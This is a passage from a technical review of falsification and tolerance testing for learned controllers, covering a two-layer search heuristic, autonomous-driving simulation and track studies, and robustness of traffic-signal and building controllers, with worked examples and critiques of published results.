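The heuristic brought the nearest violation closer in four of the six systems. In the other two, the distance increased, from 0.110 to 0.138 in cruise control and from 0.296 to 0.319 in the water tank. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the heuristic is effective. If it had no effect, it would still do better in at least four of six systems about 34% of the time by chance.

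The 2024 results include no measure of variation between runs, but four of the plain CMA-ES rows seem to be the 2023 runs, whose spread is known. In cruise control, the heuristic's best result, 0.138, falls within the plain runs' range of 0.11 to 0.17, so the apparent setback could easily be chance. The lander's improvement from 0.026 to 0.020 could also easily be chance, since the plain runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.08.

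CarCircle is the only system that gives convincing evidence that the trajectory-similarity heuristic helps. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran 12 searches on it, with CMA-ES or random settings and two or three adjustable parameters, and none found a violation nearer than 0.10. The search that used trajectory similarity found one at 0.068.

The cart-pole's 0.256 is lower than 0.285, but only slightly lower than the 0.26 that random sampling had already reached. For CarRun, the 2023 runs reached 0.14 with plain CMA-ES and 0.15 with random sampling. If the two versions scaled the parameters in the same way, both results are nearer than the 0.156 found with the heuristic.

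It is also unclear how the heuristic would perform with more parameters. The 2023 version includes searches with three and four parameters, but these did not use the heuristic, and the 2024 results that can be matched all have two. Searches with more parameters would be a more interesting test because they have many more directions to choose between.

### What the violation counts measure

Zhang and colleagues also report how many violations each search found and how far these were from the nominal setting on average.

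| System | Violations: one layer | CMA-ES | With similarity | Average distance: one layer | CMA-ES | With similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 90 | 69 | 79 | 0.399 | 0.449 | 0.417 |
| Lunar lander | – | 74 | 84 | – | 0.222 | 0.293 |
| CarCircle | 11 | 22 | 57 | 0.255 | 0.219 | 0.454 |
| CarRun | 25 | 68 | 109 | 0.249 | 0.449 | 0.399 |
| Cruise control | – | 43 | 110 | – | 0.323 | 0.415 |
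| Water tank | 300 | 54 | 45 | 0.443 | 0.454 | 0.533 |

Zhang and colleagues count more violations as better, and by that measure the heuristic does best in five of the six systems. But a search for the smallest deviation doesn't need many violations. Suppose a search in the lane example covers steering losses from 0 to 50%. Random settings will violate the requirement 84% of the time, since every loss above 8% fails. A search that homes in on the boundary will run roughly half its tests just below 8%, where the requirement still holds, so it will find fewer violations even though it is far better at finding the smallest deviation. They give the same explanation for the low counts of the plain two-layer search.

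For cruise control, the search found 110 violations instead of 43 when it used the trajectory-similarity heuristic, but the nearest one was further away.

Counts from one-layer and two-layer searches may not measure the same thing. A two-layer search tests 100 settings per run, so it can find at most 300 violating settings in three runs. A one-layer search can use a different setting in each of its 10,000 simulations. The water tank's total of exactly 300 looks like the result of a cap of 100 per run, but the paper doesn't mention one.

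The average distance rose in four systems when the similarity was added, and in CarCircle it more than doubled. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration. The formula should also have this effect, because a score that rewards unfamiliar behaviour tends to move the search outwards. In CarCircle the larger average distance may have been worthwhile, if the wider search led to the violation at 0.068.

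### Learned and classical controllers

Unlike the other counts, the share of settings that failed in the 2023 random searches estimates how much of the range lies outside the tolerance, because those settings were spread evenly over the range. The estimate leaves out any violations that the lower search missed. The next table gives this share, out of 300 settings, and the nearest violation found by either random sampling or CMA-ES.

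| System | Classical: nearest | Classical: share failing | Learned: nearest | Learned: share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.38 | 9% | 0.26 | 22% |
| Lunar lander | 0.03 | 24% | 0.03 | 33% |
| Cruise control | 0.64 | 0.3% | 0.11 | 18% |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 36% | 0.30 | 30% |

The gap is widest in cruise control, where random sampling found one violation for the classical controller in 300 settings and CMA-ES found five. In the lander, the two controllers' nearest violations are equally close, but the learned controller fails over more of the range. Comparing only the smallest deviation that causes a violation would have missed this difference.

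The water tank results are the opposite on both measures. Zhang and colleagues observe that the classical controllers have larger safe regions in the other three systems, but say that this comparison was not the purpose of the study. The comparison is only weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because it includes just one per system.

On the grid maps, ρ usually declines smoothly for the classical controllers but can fall suddenly for the learned ones. With the SAC cruise controller, ρ drops abruptly when the maximum acceleration of the vehicle ahead reaches about 0.17. With the TD3 water-tank controller, it goes from positive to negative at an inflow rate of about 0.1. A clearly positive ρ at one setting is therefore poor evidence about the next setting, and a search guided by ρ has little indication that it is close to the point where ρ becomes negative. Trajectory similarity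 might help if the controller's behaviour starts to change before ρ does, but the experiments don't examine that.

### Replications and competing methods

There seems to be no published replication of these experiments, although Zhang and colleagues have released their code and results. The annual falsification competition that Khandait and colleagues report on is not a substitute for one, because it covers only the lower layer's task.

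The nearest alternatives solve somewhat different problems. VerifAI, an earlier tool, searches over environmental features, such as brightness, that might confuse a learned perception system connected to a classical controller. Parameter synthesis, which Beaudin and colleagues study, looks for settings at which a requirement holds. Zhang and colleagues call parameter synthesis the dual of falsification, and existing tools such as Breach can do both. Other researchers have used two-layer searches to find bad runs in a fixed system rather than small changes to the system itself.

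## Tolerance of driving controllers in autonomous vehicles

In the cruise-control system that Zhang and colleagues tested, two of the three adjustable parameters described the vehicle ahead rather than the car itself. Deviations in driving often come from outside the car. A car can brake and steer as its designers intended and still crash because their assumptions about another driver, the road surface or the light were wrong.

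### Driving requirements as formulas

Signal Temporal Logic can express most basic driving requirements as short formulas. The limits in the table below are illustrative. In the formulas, y is the car's distance from the middle of its lane in metres, v is its speed in metres per second, and the gap is the distance to the car ahead.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never hit the car ahead | □(gap > 0) |
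| Always keep a safe distance | □(gap ≥ d_safe) |
| Restore a safe distance within 5 seconds of losing it | □◇[0,5](gap ≥ d_safe) |
| Stay in the lane | □(−0.8 ≤ y ≤ 0.8) |
| Obey the speed limit | □(v ≤ 30) |

The safe distance d_safe depends on both cars' speeds. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it as

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f·τ,

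where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is the hardest braking either car can manage, and τ is the follower's reaction delay. They assume that a is 10 m/s² and τ is 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the first term is zero and the safe distance is 7.5 metres.

A requirement to keep this distance at all times may be too strict for real traffic, because another car can cut in at any moment. The version with "eventually" gives the controller 5 seconds to drop back.

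### How hard the car ahead may brake

Wang and colleagues' formula assumes that both cars can brake equally hard, but in the following constructed example they may brake at different rates. Two cars travel at 25 m/s when the leader brakes at B m/s² until it stops. The follower reacts after 1 second and then brakes at 6 m/s².

The follower covers 25 metres before it starts braking and 25²/(2 × 6) ≈ 52.1 metres while braking, or 77.1 metres in total. The leader covers 25²/(2B) = 312.5/B metres. To avoid a collision, the follower therefore needs a gap of at least

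77.1 − 312.5/B metres.

This is 25 metres if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and 32.4 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². (For B below about 4.8, the cars are closest while both are still moving and the formula no longer applies, but the gap needed is then under 13 metres.)

A controller that keeps a 30-metre gap can tolerate any B up to about 6.6, 11% above the nominal value of 6. The same calculation covers other deviations.

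| Deviation | What it changes | Largest change tolerated alone |
|---|---|---|
| The leader brakes harder | B | 11% |
| The follower's tyres grip less | Its braking of 6 m/s² | A loss of 9% |
| The follower is heavier but has the same brake force | Its braking of 6 m/s² | 9.6% more mass |
| The brakes respond late | The 1-second reaction | 0.2 seconds |
| The distance sensor reads too high | The true gap when the sensor shows 30 metres | 5 metres |

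As in the lane example, small changes add up. Each of these changes would be harmless alone, but if the leader brakes 5% harder, the follower brakes 5% less hard and the follower's reaction takes 5% longer, the gap needed is 31.5 metres and the cars collide.

Deviations can also cancel out. If rain weakens both cars' braking equally, the required gap stays at 25 metres, but if only the follower's tyres are worn, the gap increases. An engineer who varies each car's grip separately will find violations that seldom occur in rain, while one who uses a single grip value for the whole road will miss the effect of worn tyres.

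The controller's tolerance also depends on speed. At 30 m/s, the follower needs 30 metres even when both cars brake at 6 m/s², so a controller that keeps a fixed gap of 30 metres cannot tolerate any harmful deviation. A controller that stays 1.2 seconds behind the leader would keep a gap of 36 metres at that speed and could tolerate a leader that brakes about 9% harder.

A real leader may brake, release the brake and brake again. In a two-layer search, the upper layer could set the limit B, and the lower layer could search for the worst braking pattern within it. For the lower-layer search, Wang and colleagues use a falsifier that sets the leader's starting position, speed and acceleration over time, and they then train on the results.

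### Searching for dangerous scenes with VerifAI and Scenic

The car-following example has a handful of parameters, but a street scene has thousands of details, and a camera turns them into millions of pixel values. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) describes a toolkit that searches over meaningful features of the scene instead of pixels, such as the position, heading and colour of each car. The toolkit runs the usual falsification loop with sets of feature values as candidates. It stores any violation in an error table with one column per feature, so that an engineer can look for what the failures have in common. Its search methods include the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts its sampling towards values that gave a low ρ.

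An engineer can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. For example, a Scenic program can place a parked car 5 to 8 metres behind another and at most half a metre from the lane's centre line. *Scenic* (2020) explains that a program can also put a distribution on any parameter the simulator exposes, so in principle it could vary tyre friction or vehicle mass.

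VerifAI and Scenic do not solve the minimum tolerance problem by themselves. VerifAI's samplers search for a low ρ and do not measure distance from a nominal scene, so the deviations stay small only if the engineer sets narrow ranges. The engineer could use the probabilities in a Scenic program to see which violations are likely.

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, extended the tools to scenes in which other road users react to the car. Running five simulations at once made the search about three to five times as fast. They also tested a car at a junction with five other vehicles, with a separate requirement for each vehicle that its centre stay at least 5 metres from the car's. They searched for a run that broke all five requirements. The search found none when it used a single combined score, but the parallel search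 broke all five when it used five separate scores and an order of priority. A combined ρ is the largest of the five margins, so it reflects only the vehicle furthest from violating its requirement.

### Deviations that affect perception

In one of VerifAI's tests, a car had to steer round a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search varied the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. When the vehicle behind the cones was orange, the network missed the cones, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

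A change in cone color can stop the controller from receiving any report of the cones, so it cannot respond to them. After a change in dynamics, such as added mass, the controller still receives the true speed and can partly compensate for the slower acceleration. Changes in mass are also easy to compare, since a 10% increase is larger than a 5% increase, but it is unclear how to measure the distance between orange and blue. Detection can also fail suddenly, so ρ may give little warning that a failure is close.

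Dreossi and colleagues also tested a learned cart-pole controller by varying the pole's mass and length and the cart's starting position and angle. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations. They describe the simulations both as randomly sampled and as guided by the reward, so 3.8% may not be the share of the tested range in which the controller fails.

Engineers can sometimes express a perception failure as a measurable quantity. If the follower in the car-following example fails to detect the leader for one extra second, its reaction takes 2 seconds and it needs a gap of 50 metres. A gap of 30 metres allows only 0.2 seconds of lost detection. If the distance sensor reads 10% too high, a controller with a target gap of 30 metres keeps a true gap of 27.3 metres and can tolerate only a 5% increase in the leader's braking instead of 11%.

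### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

VerifAI finds failures in a simulator. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked whether such failures also happen to a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo. Apollo is an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so the results concern a full driving system rather than one controller trained by reinforcement learning.

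Researchers made a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right and a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The requirement, □(distance > 2.5 metres), was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

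About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Cases chosen from simulation | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Two that failed | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Three that passed but lay close to failing cases | 10 | 1 |
| Two that passed and lay among other passing cases | 5 | 0 |

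The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. If its results were unrelated to what happened on the track, the cases that failed in simulation would produce at least five of the six violations less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. But with only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one case, the simulated car came within 4.8 metres of the pedestrian, while the real car's closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Fremont and colleagues also fed data from four track runs back into the simulator and compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, the largest mismatch between two paths in metres or seconds. The average distance between real and simulated paths was 5 to 11. The largest margin in the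 seven simulated cases was smaller, at 3.45 metres, so a pass in this simulator cannot guarantee a pass on the track.

The track results also show a weakness in the formula. The run with the collision had a ρ of −0.44, but another run without a collision had −0.92. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian beside the car can be closer to its centre without being hit than one hit by the front bumper. A search that minimises this ρ may therefore not find the most dangerous run.

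Apollo's planning caused four of the six violations, usually by switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. A wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path caused another. The collision came from a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second.

These tests varied only the pedestrian's behaviour, so they provide no direct evidence about whether simulated failures caused by changes in the car, such as weaker brakes, also occur in reality.

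### A verified racing car with unreliable lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested reinforcement-learning controllers on a small racing car. The car drove along hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s and steered using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Twelve of the controllers used 21 beams. For seven of these twelve, the reachability tool Verisig proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, including a turn.

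The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a surface deflects a laser beam, the lidar registers open space in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues ran each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall. The table groups their results by training algorithm and by whether Verisig produced a proof.

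| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces uncovered, one controller with a proof was safe in none of its ten runs and another in only two. The proofs were correct for a model in which every beam returns the true distance. With the surfaces covered, controllers without a proof did almost as well as those with one.

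With the surfaces covered, the DDPG and TD3 controllers were also about equally safe. Their tolerance to missing beams differed greatly, but this was apparent only in the uncovered hallway. The difficulty of the proofs was some indication of the difference, since Verisig had to split the starting positions into smaller pieces for the two DDPG controllers it verified than for the five TD3 controllers.

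Ivanov and colleagues then added the fault to their simulator by making five beams fail at random near the turn. Four controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real hallway with uncovered surfaces, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Once the simulator included the right deviation, its ranking of the controllers was consistent with the real results, but the researchers knew to include that deviation only because they had seen the real car crash. They could not train a controller that coped with these faults.

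### Simulators that disagree

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than building a track test. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using a pedestrian-detection system. A search in PreScan found 229 unsafe scenarios, but only 78 of them (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 unsafe scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. The scenes were deliberately simple, though, with a straight road and no buildings. The one consistent finding was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe in both simulators.

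*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that one lane-keeping model failed on a road in two simulators but passed on the same road in a third. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests changed their outcome when repeated in the same simulator.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) run a sample of scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, and train a classifier to predict when the two will give the same verdict. During the search for failures, they use the fast simulator only for scenarios where the classifier is confident that the two will agree. Compared with using the detailed simulator alone, this method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator, while running that simulator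 31% fewer times.

This could reduce the computation needed for the lower layer of a tolerance search. The classifier would probably need the deviation δ as an input, because two simulators that give similar results for a nominal car may give different results for one with worn tyres. A failure confirmed in the detailed simulator also might not occur in a real car.

### Recent tests of learned driving systems

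Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated errors in perception from errors in movement. They tested two driving systems on a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One was a neural network that had learned to steer from camera images by imitating recorded drives. The other was a modular system that used lidar to detect obstacles and then planned a path.

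They tested each system in four ways: entirely in simulation, in a real car with simulated sensor data, in mixed reality (virtual objects added to real sensor data), and in the real world. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
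| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Even for the same neural network, simulation produced both false failures and false successes. A tolerance search in this simulator would have wrongly counted the nominal system as a failure on the first track and as a success in the unfamiliar room.

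Perception was the main cause. Although the simulated car's movement was far from accurate, with a left-turn radius about 45% too small, the modular system completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the true positions of the obstacles. Adjusting only steering and speed multipliers, as in CarRun, would have missed the deviation in perception, which mattered most for these systems.

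Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all four rows, although each row had only three to eight runs. It needs a physical car running in real time, so it can't replace the 10,000 simulations in one run of the two-layer search. It may be better suited to checking the few nearest violations that the search finds.

Few studies check whether tests in simulation and in the real world reach the same verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies, of which 34 report any safety outcome, such as a collision rate, and only 8 report how often tests pass or how often a human has to take over. Many more compare images or paths, but a more realistic image does not show that the car would pass or fail the same tests.

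Other recent work tries to make the simulated scenes more realistic. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) rebuilds reported crashes in the driving simulator CARLA and creates 2,000 random variants of each. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) builds tests for a driving policy from records of real failures, and 17 of its 20 scenes matched their templates completely. A scene based on a real failure is more likely to be possible, but the car's behaviour in it still depends on the simulator.

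Recorded sensor data can help engineers check simulated perception failures without a new track test. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) describes an algorithm that takes a Scenic program describing a simulated failure and finds matching moments in real recordings. Engineers can then run the perception system on those recordings to see whether it fails in the same way. They can't test braking or steering this way, because the recording stays the same whatever the controller does.

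## Tolerance in smart-city systems: traffic signals, buildings and water

Zhang and colleagues cite smart cities and autonomous vehicles as reasons to study tolerance, but none of their six test systems is a city system. The water tank comes closest, since a city also has to keep its reservoirs between a minimum and a maximum level. Nobody seems to have published a tolerance falsification of a learned controller for traffic signals or for a whole city.

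Related research covers parts of the problem. Traffic engineers have measured how much longer journeys take when demand changes, a lane closes or detectors fail. Computer scientists have extended STL to city requirements, mainly to monitor sensor data, and control theorists have calculated the resilience of simple building models.

Almost all work on learned signal controllers takes place in simulators. In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) wrote that they knew of no city that had deployed one, and listed unreliable detectors and communications among the obstacles. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) still described such controllers as largely undeployed.

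### City requirements as formulas

Many city requirements fit plain STL. The limits below are illustrative, and an approach is a road leading into an intersection.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every approach with a waiting vehicle gets a green light within 120 seconds | □(waitingᵢ → ◇[0,120] greenᵢ) for each approach i |
| No queue exceeds 20 vehicles | □(queueᵢ ≤ 20) for each approach i |
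| A room stays at 20–24 °C from 8:00 to 18:00 | □[8,18](20 ≤ T ≤ 24), in hours from midnight |
| A reservoir stays between 2 and 5 metres deep | □(2 ≤ level ≤ 5) |

A light is either green or not, so ρ for the first formula has the plateaus that make a search harder. An engineer can avoid them by adding a timer wᵢ that starts when a vehicle reaches a red light and resets at the next green. The requirement becomes □(wᵢ ≤ 120), and ρ is 120 minus the longest wait in seconds.

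Plain STL is awkward for requirements that only a certain share of locations must meet. Suppose a district has 100 sensors, and at least 90% of them must show acceptable air quality throughout the next two hours. STL has no operator for counting, so the formula would have to list every group of 90 sensors that could meet the requirement, and there are about 17 trillion such groups.

Treating the share of acceptable sensors at each moment as one more signal would express a different requirement. If ten sensors exceed the limit for 12 minutes each, one after another, 90% of them are acceptable at every moment, but none is acceptable for the full two hours.

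Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *SaSTL*, add two operators to STL for such cases. One combines readings from several places into an average, sum, maximum or minimum. The other, C, counts the places where a formula holds. They write a 90% requirement for particulate pollution as

C^avg_D(□[0,2](pollution < moderate)) > 0.9,

where D selects every location labelled "street" and "avg" turns the count into a share. Because □ is inside C, each street has to stay below the limit for the full two hours before it counts.

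SaSTL's designers also collected 1,000 requirements from city codes, laws and standards, and found that 51.9% involved aggregation over an area. By their count, STL can express 18.4% of the 1,000, two earlier spatial extensions 43.1% each, and SaSTL 95%. They designed SaSTL after studying these requirements, so it may express a smaller share of a new set.

The 2019 version gives only a true-or-false verdict, whereas a search needs a robustness value. *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* (2021) provides one, ρ, but its definition contains an error. If at least k places must satisfy a formula, ρ should be the kth largest of the local values, but the printed definition takes the kth smallest. Suppose at least four of five sensors must satisfy the formula, and their margins are 6, 4, 3, −1 and −2. The fourth largest value is −1, a violation, while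 the fourth smallest is 4, which would count as satisfied. The paper's own numerical example uses the kth largest.

### A constructed intersection

In this invented example, the tolerance of a signal controller depends on how long the requirement must hold. An intersection can let through 810 vehicles an hour, and its nominal demand is 750. The queue starts empty and must not exceed 20 vehicles. The deviation is a constant percentage rise in demand.

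An 8% rise brings demand to 810 vehicles an hour, which the intersection can absorb. A 10% rise brings it to 825, so the queue grows by 15 vehicles an hour and reaches the limit after 80 minutes. The queue is 15 vehicles after one hour and 30 after two, which gives ρ values of 5 and −10. The controller therefore tolerates a 10% rise if the requirement lasts one hour but not two.

For a requirement lasting H hours, the largest tolerated rise is (60 + 20/H)/750.

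| Length of the requirement | Largest tolerated rise in demand |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13.3% |
| 1 hour | 10.7% |
| 2 hours | 9.3% |
| 8 hours | 8.3% |
| Unlimited | 8.0% |

A simulation has to run for at least as long as the period the requirement covers, so a one-hour test can't reveal the failure at 10%. Nguyen and colleagues simulate one hour per run, which is long enough to compare travel times but too short to detect a slowly growing queue.

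A constant rise is also a poor model of a rush hour. Suppose demand is 30% above nominal for 20 minutes, then returns to 750 for the rest of a two-hour period. The average rise is only 5%, which the intersection could absorb indefinitely if spread evenly. But during the surge, the queue passes the limit within eight minutes and grows to 55 vehicles. A search over demand should therefore vary the height and length of a surge as well as the average.

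Capacity can also change, for instance when a delivery van blocks part of a lane. As in the lane example, changes that are harmless on their own add up. A 5% rise in demand combined with a 5% loss of capacity takes the queue past 20 after 67 minutes.

The calculation assumes that vehicles arrive at a steady rate and ignores the short queue that forms at every red light. If arrivals are independent and random, with an average of 810 an hour, the number arriving in two hours has a standard deviation of about 40, twice the queue limit. An 8% rise would then break the two-hour requirement more often than not. Under strict satisfaction, the requirement would fail even at nominal demand, because a long enough burst of arrivals is always possible.

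### Learned signal controllers under changed conditions

The most recent results concern detector failures. *Sim2Signal* trains a controller with DQN in one simulator and tests it unchanged in a second simulator that stands in for the real city. The table shows average travel times in seconds at one intersection. The failure level is presumably the probability that a detector stops working.

| Failure level | Learned controller | Fixed-time | MaxPressure |
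|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 154 | 198 | 273 |
| 0.20 | 154 | 198 | 269 |
| 0.50 | 155 | 198 | 401 |
| 0.70 | 370 | 198 | 504 |

Fixed-time control follows a timetable and doesn't use detectors, so detector failures don't affect it. MaxPressure is a simple rule that gives a green light to the traffic with the largest difference between the queues before and after the intersection.

If the requirement were an average travel time of at most 200 seconds, the learned controller would tolerate the first three levels but not the fourth. Its travel time rises by only one second between 0.20 and 0.50, which would give no sign of the failure at the fourth level to an engineer who stopped at 0.50 or to a search guided by ρ. The average may also hide an approach that rarely gets a green light, which matters if detectors fail on only one road.

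These failures are simulated. *MDRC* (2026) tests whether software can reconstruct missing detector readings before they reach the controller. It uses an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels disabled.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) studied changed demand in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They trained a controller with PPO for one hypothetical intersection and compared it with actuated control, the usual practice, in which fixed rules lengthen or end a green light based on detector readings. On the demand pattern used for training, the learned controller cut average delay by 11% to 30%, depending on the direction of travel.

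Kwesiga and colleagues then changed the vehicles' origins and destinations, and measured how far each new pattern differed from the training pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. At a difference of 0.216, the learned controller still beat actuated control for most movements. At 0.603, it caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight on or turning left. The actuated signals had an advantage because the researchers re-optimised their timings for each new pattern. Three new patterns are too few to show where the learned controller's tolerance ends, and the scale reduces each change in demand to one number, although demand can change in many ways.

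A good reward also does not guarantee that a controller meets a requirement. The reward in their study penalises total delay, so delays to a movement with little traffic have little effect on it. On the most unfamiliar pattern, even a second controller, trained on three patterns, delayed two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour slightly more than actuated control did. The controller could earn a good reward while drivers on a quiet approach waited longer than 120 seconds. Kwesiga and colleagues report delays but not the longest waits, so it is unclear whether this happened.

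They kept demand between 50% and 105% of capacity. Well above capacity, most green lights reach their maximum length, and learned and actuated control both behave much like a fixed timetable. No controller can serve more vehicles than the road can carry, so a failure under extreme demand reveals little about the controller.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of learned traffic-signal controller on incidents in five road networks. All three had trained without incidents. IDQN gives each intersection an independent controller, MPLight uses one shared policy based on queue differences, and FMA2C adds regional managers that set goals for the intersections. Each run had two random incidents that blocked one or more lanes. Nearby drivers slowed to about 8 km/h, and some of those who learned of the blockage took another route.

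The published index compares each test with the controller's performance in training, which mixes the effect of incidents with the ordinary loss of performance after training. The table shows the increase in average travel time from incidents alone, calculated by dividing the results with incidents by those without.

| Network | Intersections | Fixed-time | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
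| Artificial grid | 16 | 5% | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| Cologne corridor | 3 | 53% | 66% | 76% | 45% |
| Cologne region | 8 | 13% | 78% | 39% | 84% |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 7 | 50% | 151% | 85% | 35% |
| Ingolstadt region | 21 | 5% | 16% | 1% | −1% |

In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the learned controller lost proportionally more than the fixed timetable did. It was not always slower, though, because some learned controllers started from much shorter travel times. The near-zero figures for the Ingolstadt region are weak evidence of tolerance, because even without incidents, travel times there were above their training levels by 63% for MPLight and 41% for FMA2C.

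No controller was the most tolerant in every network, so a result from one city is weak evidence about another. The incidents were also random, and an average over random incidents gives little information about the worst one. A tolerance search would look for the least disruptive incident that breaks a requirement. It could describe each incident by its road, position, number of blocked lanes, start time and duration. These values stay fixed during a run, as the definition requires, even though the incident begins and ends. Distance from nominal is harder to define, because there is no obvious scale for comparing a ten-minute blockage on a main road with an hour-long one on a side street.

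### Resilience of buildings

For buildings, the closest results are bounds on resilience. Saoud and colleagues model nine rooms in a circle. At each step, every room exchanges heat with its two neighbours and loses heat to the outside, where the nominal temperature is 0 °C. Das and colleagues use a similar five-room model in continuous time. In both models, the disturbance is a change in the outside temperature.

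| Building | Requirement | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rooms starting at 24–25 °C | Stay within 20.5–25 °C and be at 21–22 °C at step 3 | ±2.23 °C |
| Nine rooms starting at 50–51 °C | Stay within 10–51 °C, be at 41–43 °C at step 4, and cool to 14–28 °C within a set time of reaching 31–35 °C | ±3.12 °C |
| Five rooms | Stay within 16–24 °C for 6 hours, and within 18–22 °C from hour 3 to hour 4 | ±0.4017 °C |

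None of these buildings has a heater or a controller, so the bounds describe how the rooms cool by themselves and provide no evidence about learned building controllers.

The first bound also doesn't follow from the published parameters. When all nine rooms have the same temperature, each step multiplies it by 0.955. Rooms at 24 °C therefore fall to 20.9 °C after three steps, below the 21 °C target, without any disturbance, so the resilience is 0 by Saoud and colleagues' definition. The second bound is plausible, although the temperatures are not. The rooms reach 41.6–42.4 °C at step 4, which allows the outside temperature to change by about 3.4 °C.

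The third bound is surprisingly small. If the model's heat-loss rate of 0.01 is per hour, an outside temperature 0.4 °C below nominal cools the rooms by less than 0.02 °C in four hours. Perhaps the rooms started very near a limit, or the method is very cautious. The bound may also apply to the rate of change in room temperature rather than to the outside temperature.

In these models, colder air outside at any moment can only make the rooms colder later. A steady cold spell is therefore the worst disturbance of its size, so the building's resilience to outside temperature also bounds the constant deviations it tolerates. This may not hold when a learned controller runs the heating, because the controller might respond badly to temperatures that rise and fall.

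Das and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Laino, Wooding and others on a logic-based resilience metric for water resource recovery facilities, which treat wastewater.

### Searching a whole network

A city's controllers affect one another, so testing each intersection separately is not enough. Suppose the intersection in the constructed example sends all its traffic to a second, which can handle 790 vehicles an hour, and the road between them holds 30 vehicles. With an 8% rise in demand, the first intersection passes its own test, but the queue at the second grows by 20 vehicles an hour and fills the road after 90 minutes. The first intersection can then release only 790 vehicles an hour, and after another hour its own queue reaches 20 vehicles.

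A single controller for the whole network would have to choose among about 9 × 10¹⁸ joint settings at every step if each of 21 signals had eight possible combinations of green lights, as Kwesiga and colleagues' intersection does. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train separate controllers, each of which sees only part of the network. A violation may then depend on several controllers making decisions at the same time that each look ordinary, and random runs will rarely produce that combination.

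Slow simulators limit the search further. A run of Zhang and colleagues' two-layer search uses 10,000 simulations, which would take about a week if simulating a network for an hour took one minute of computing. A requirement spanning two hours would double that. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that a traffic simulator has to stop repeatedly to exchange data with the controller. They shortened training by running many copies of the simulator on several computers, and a falsifier could simulate each batch of candidates in parallel the same way.

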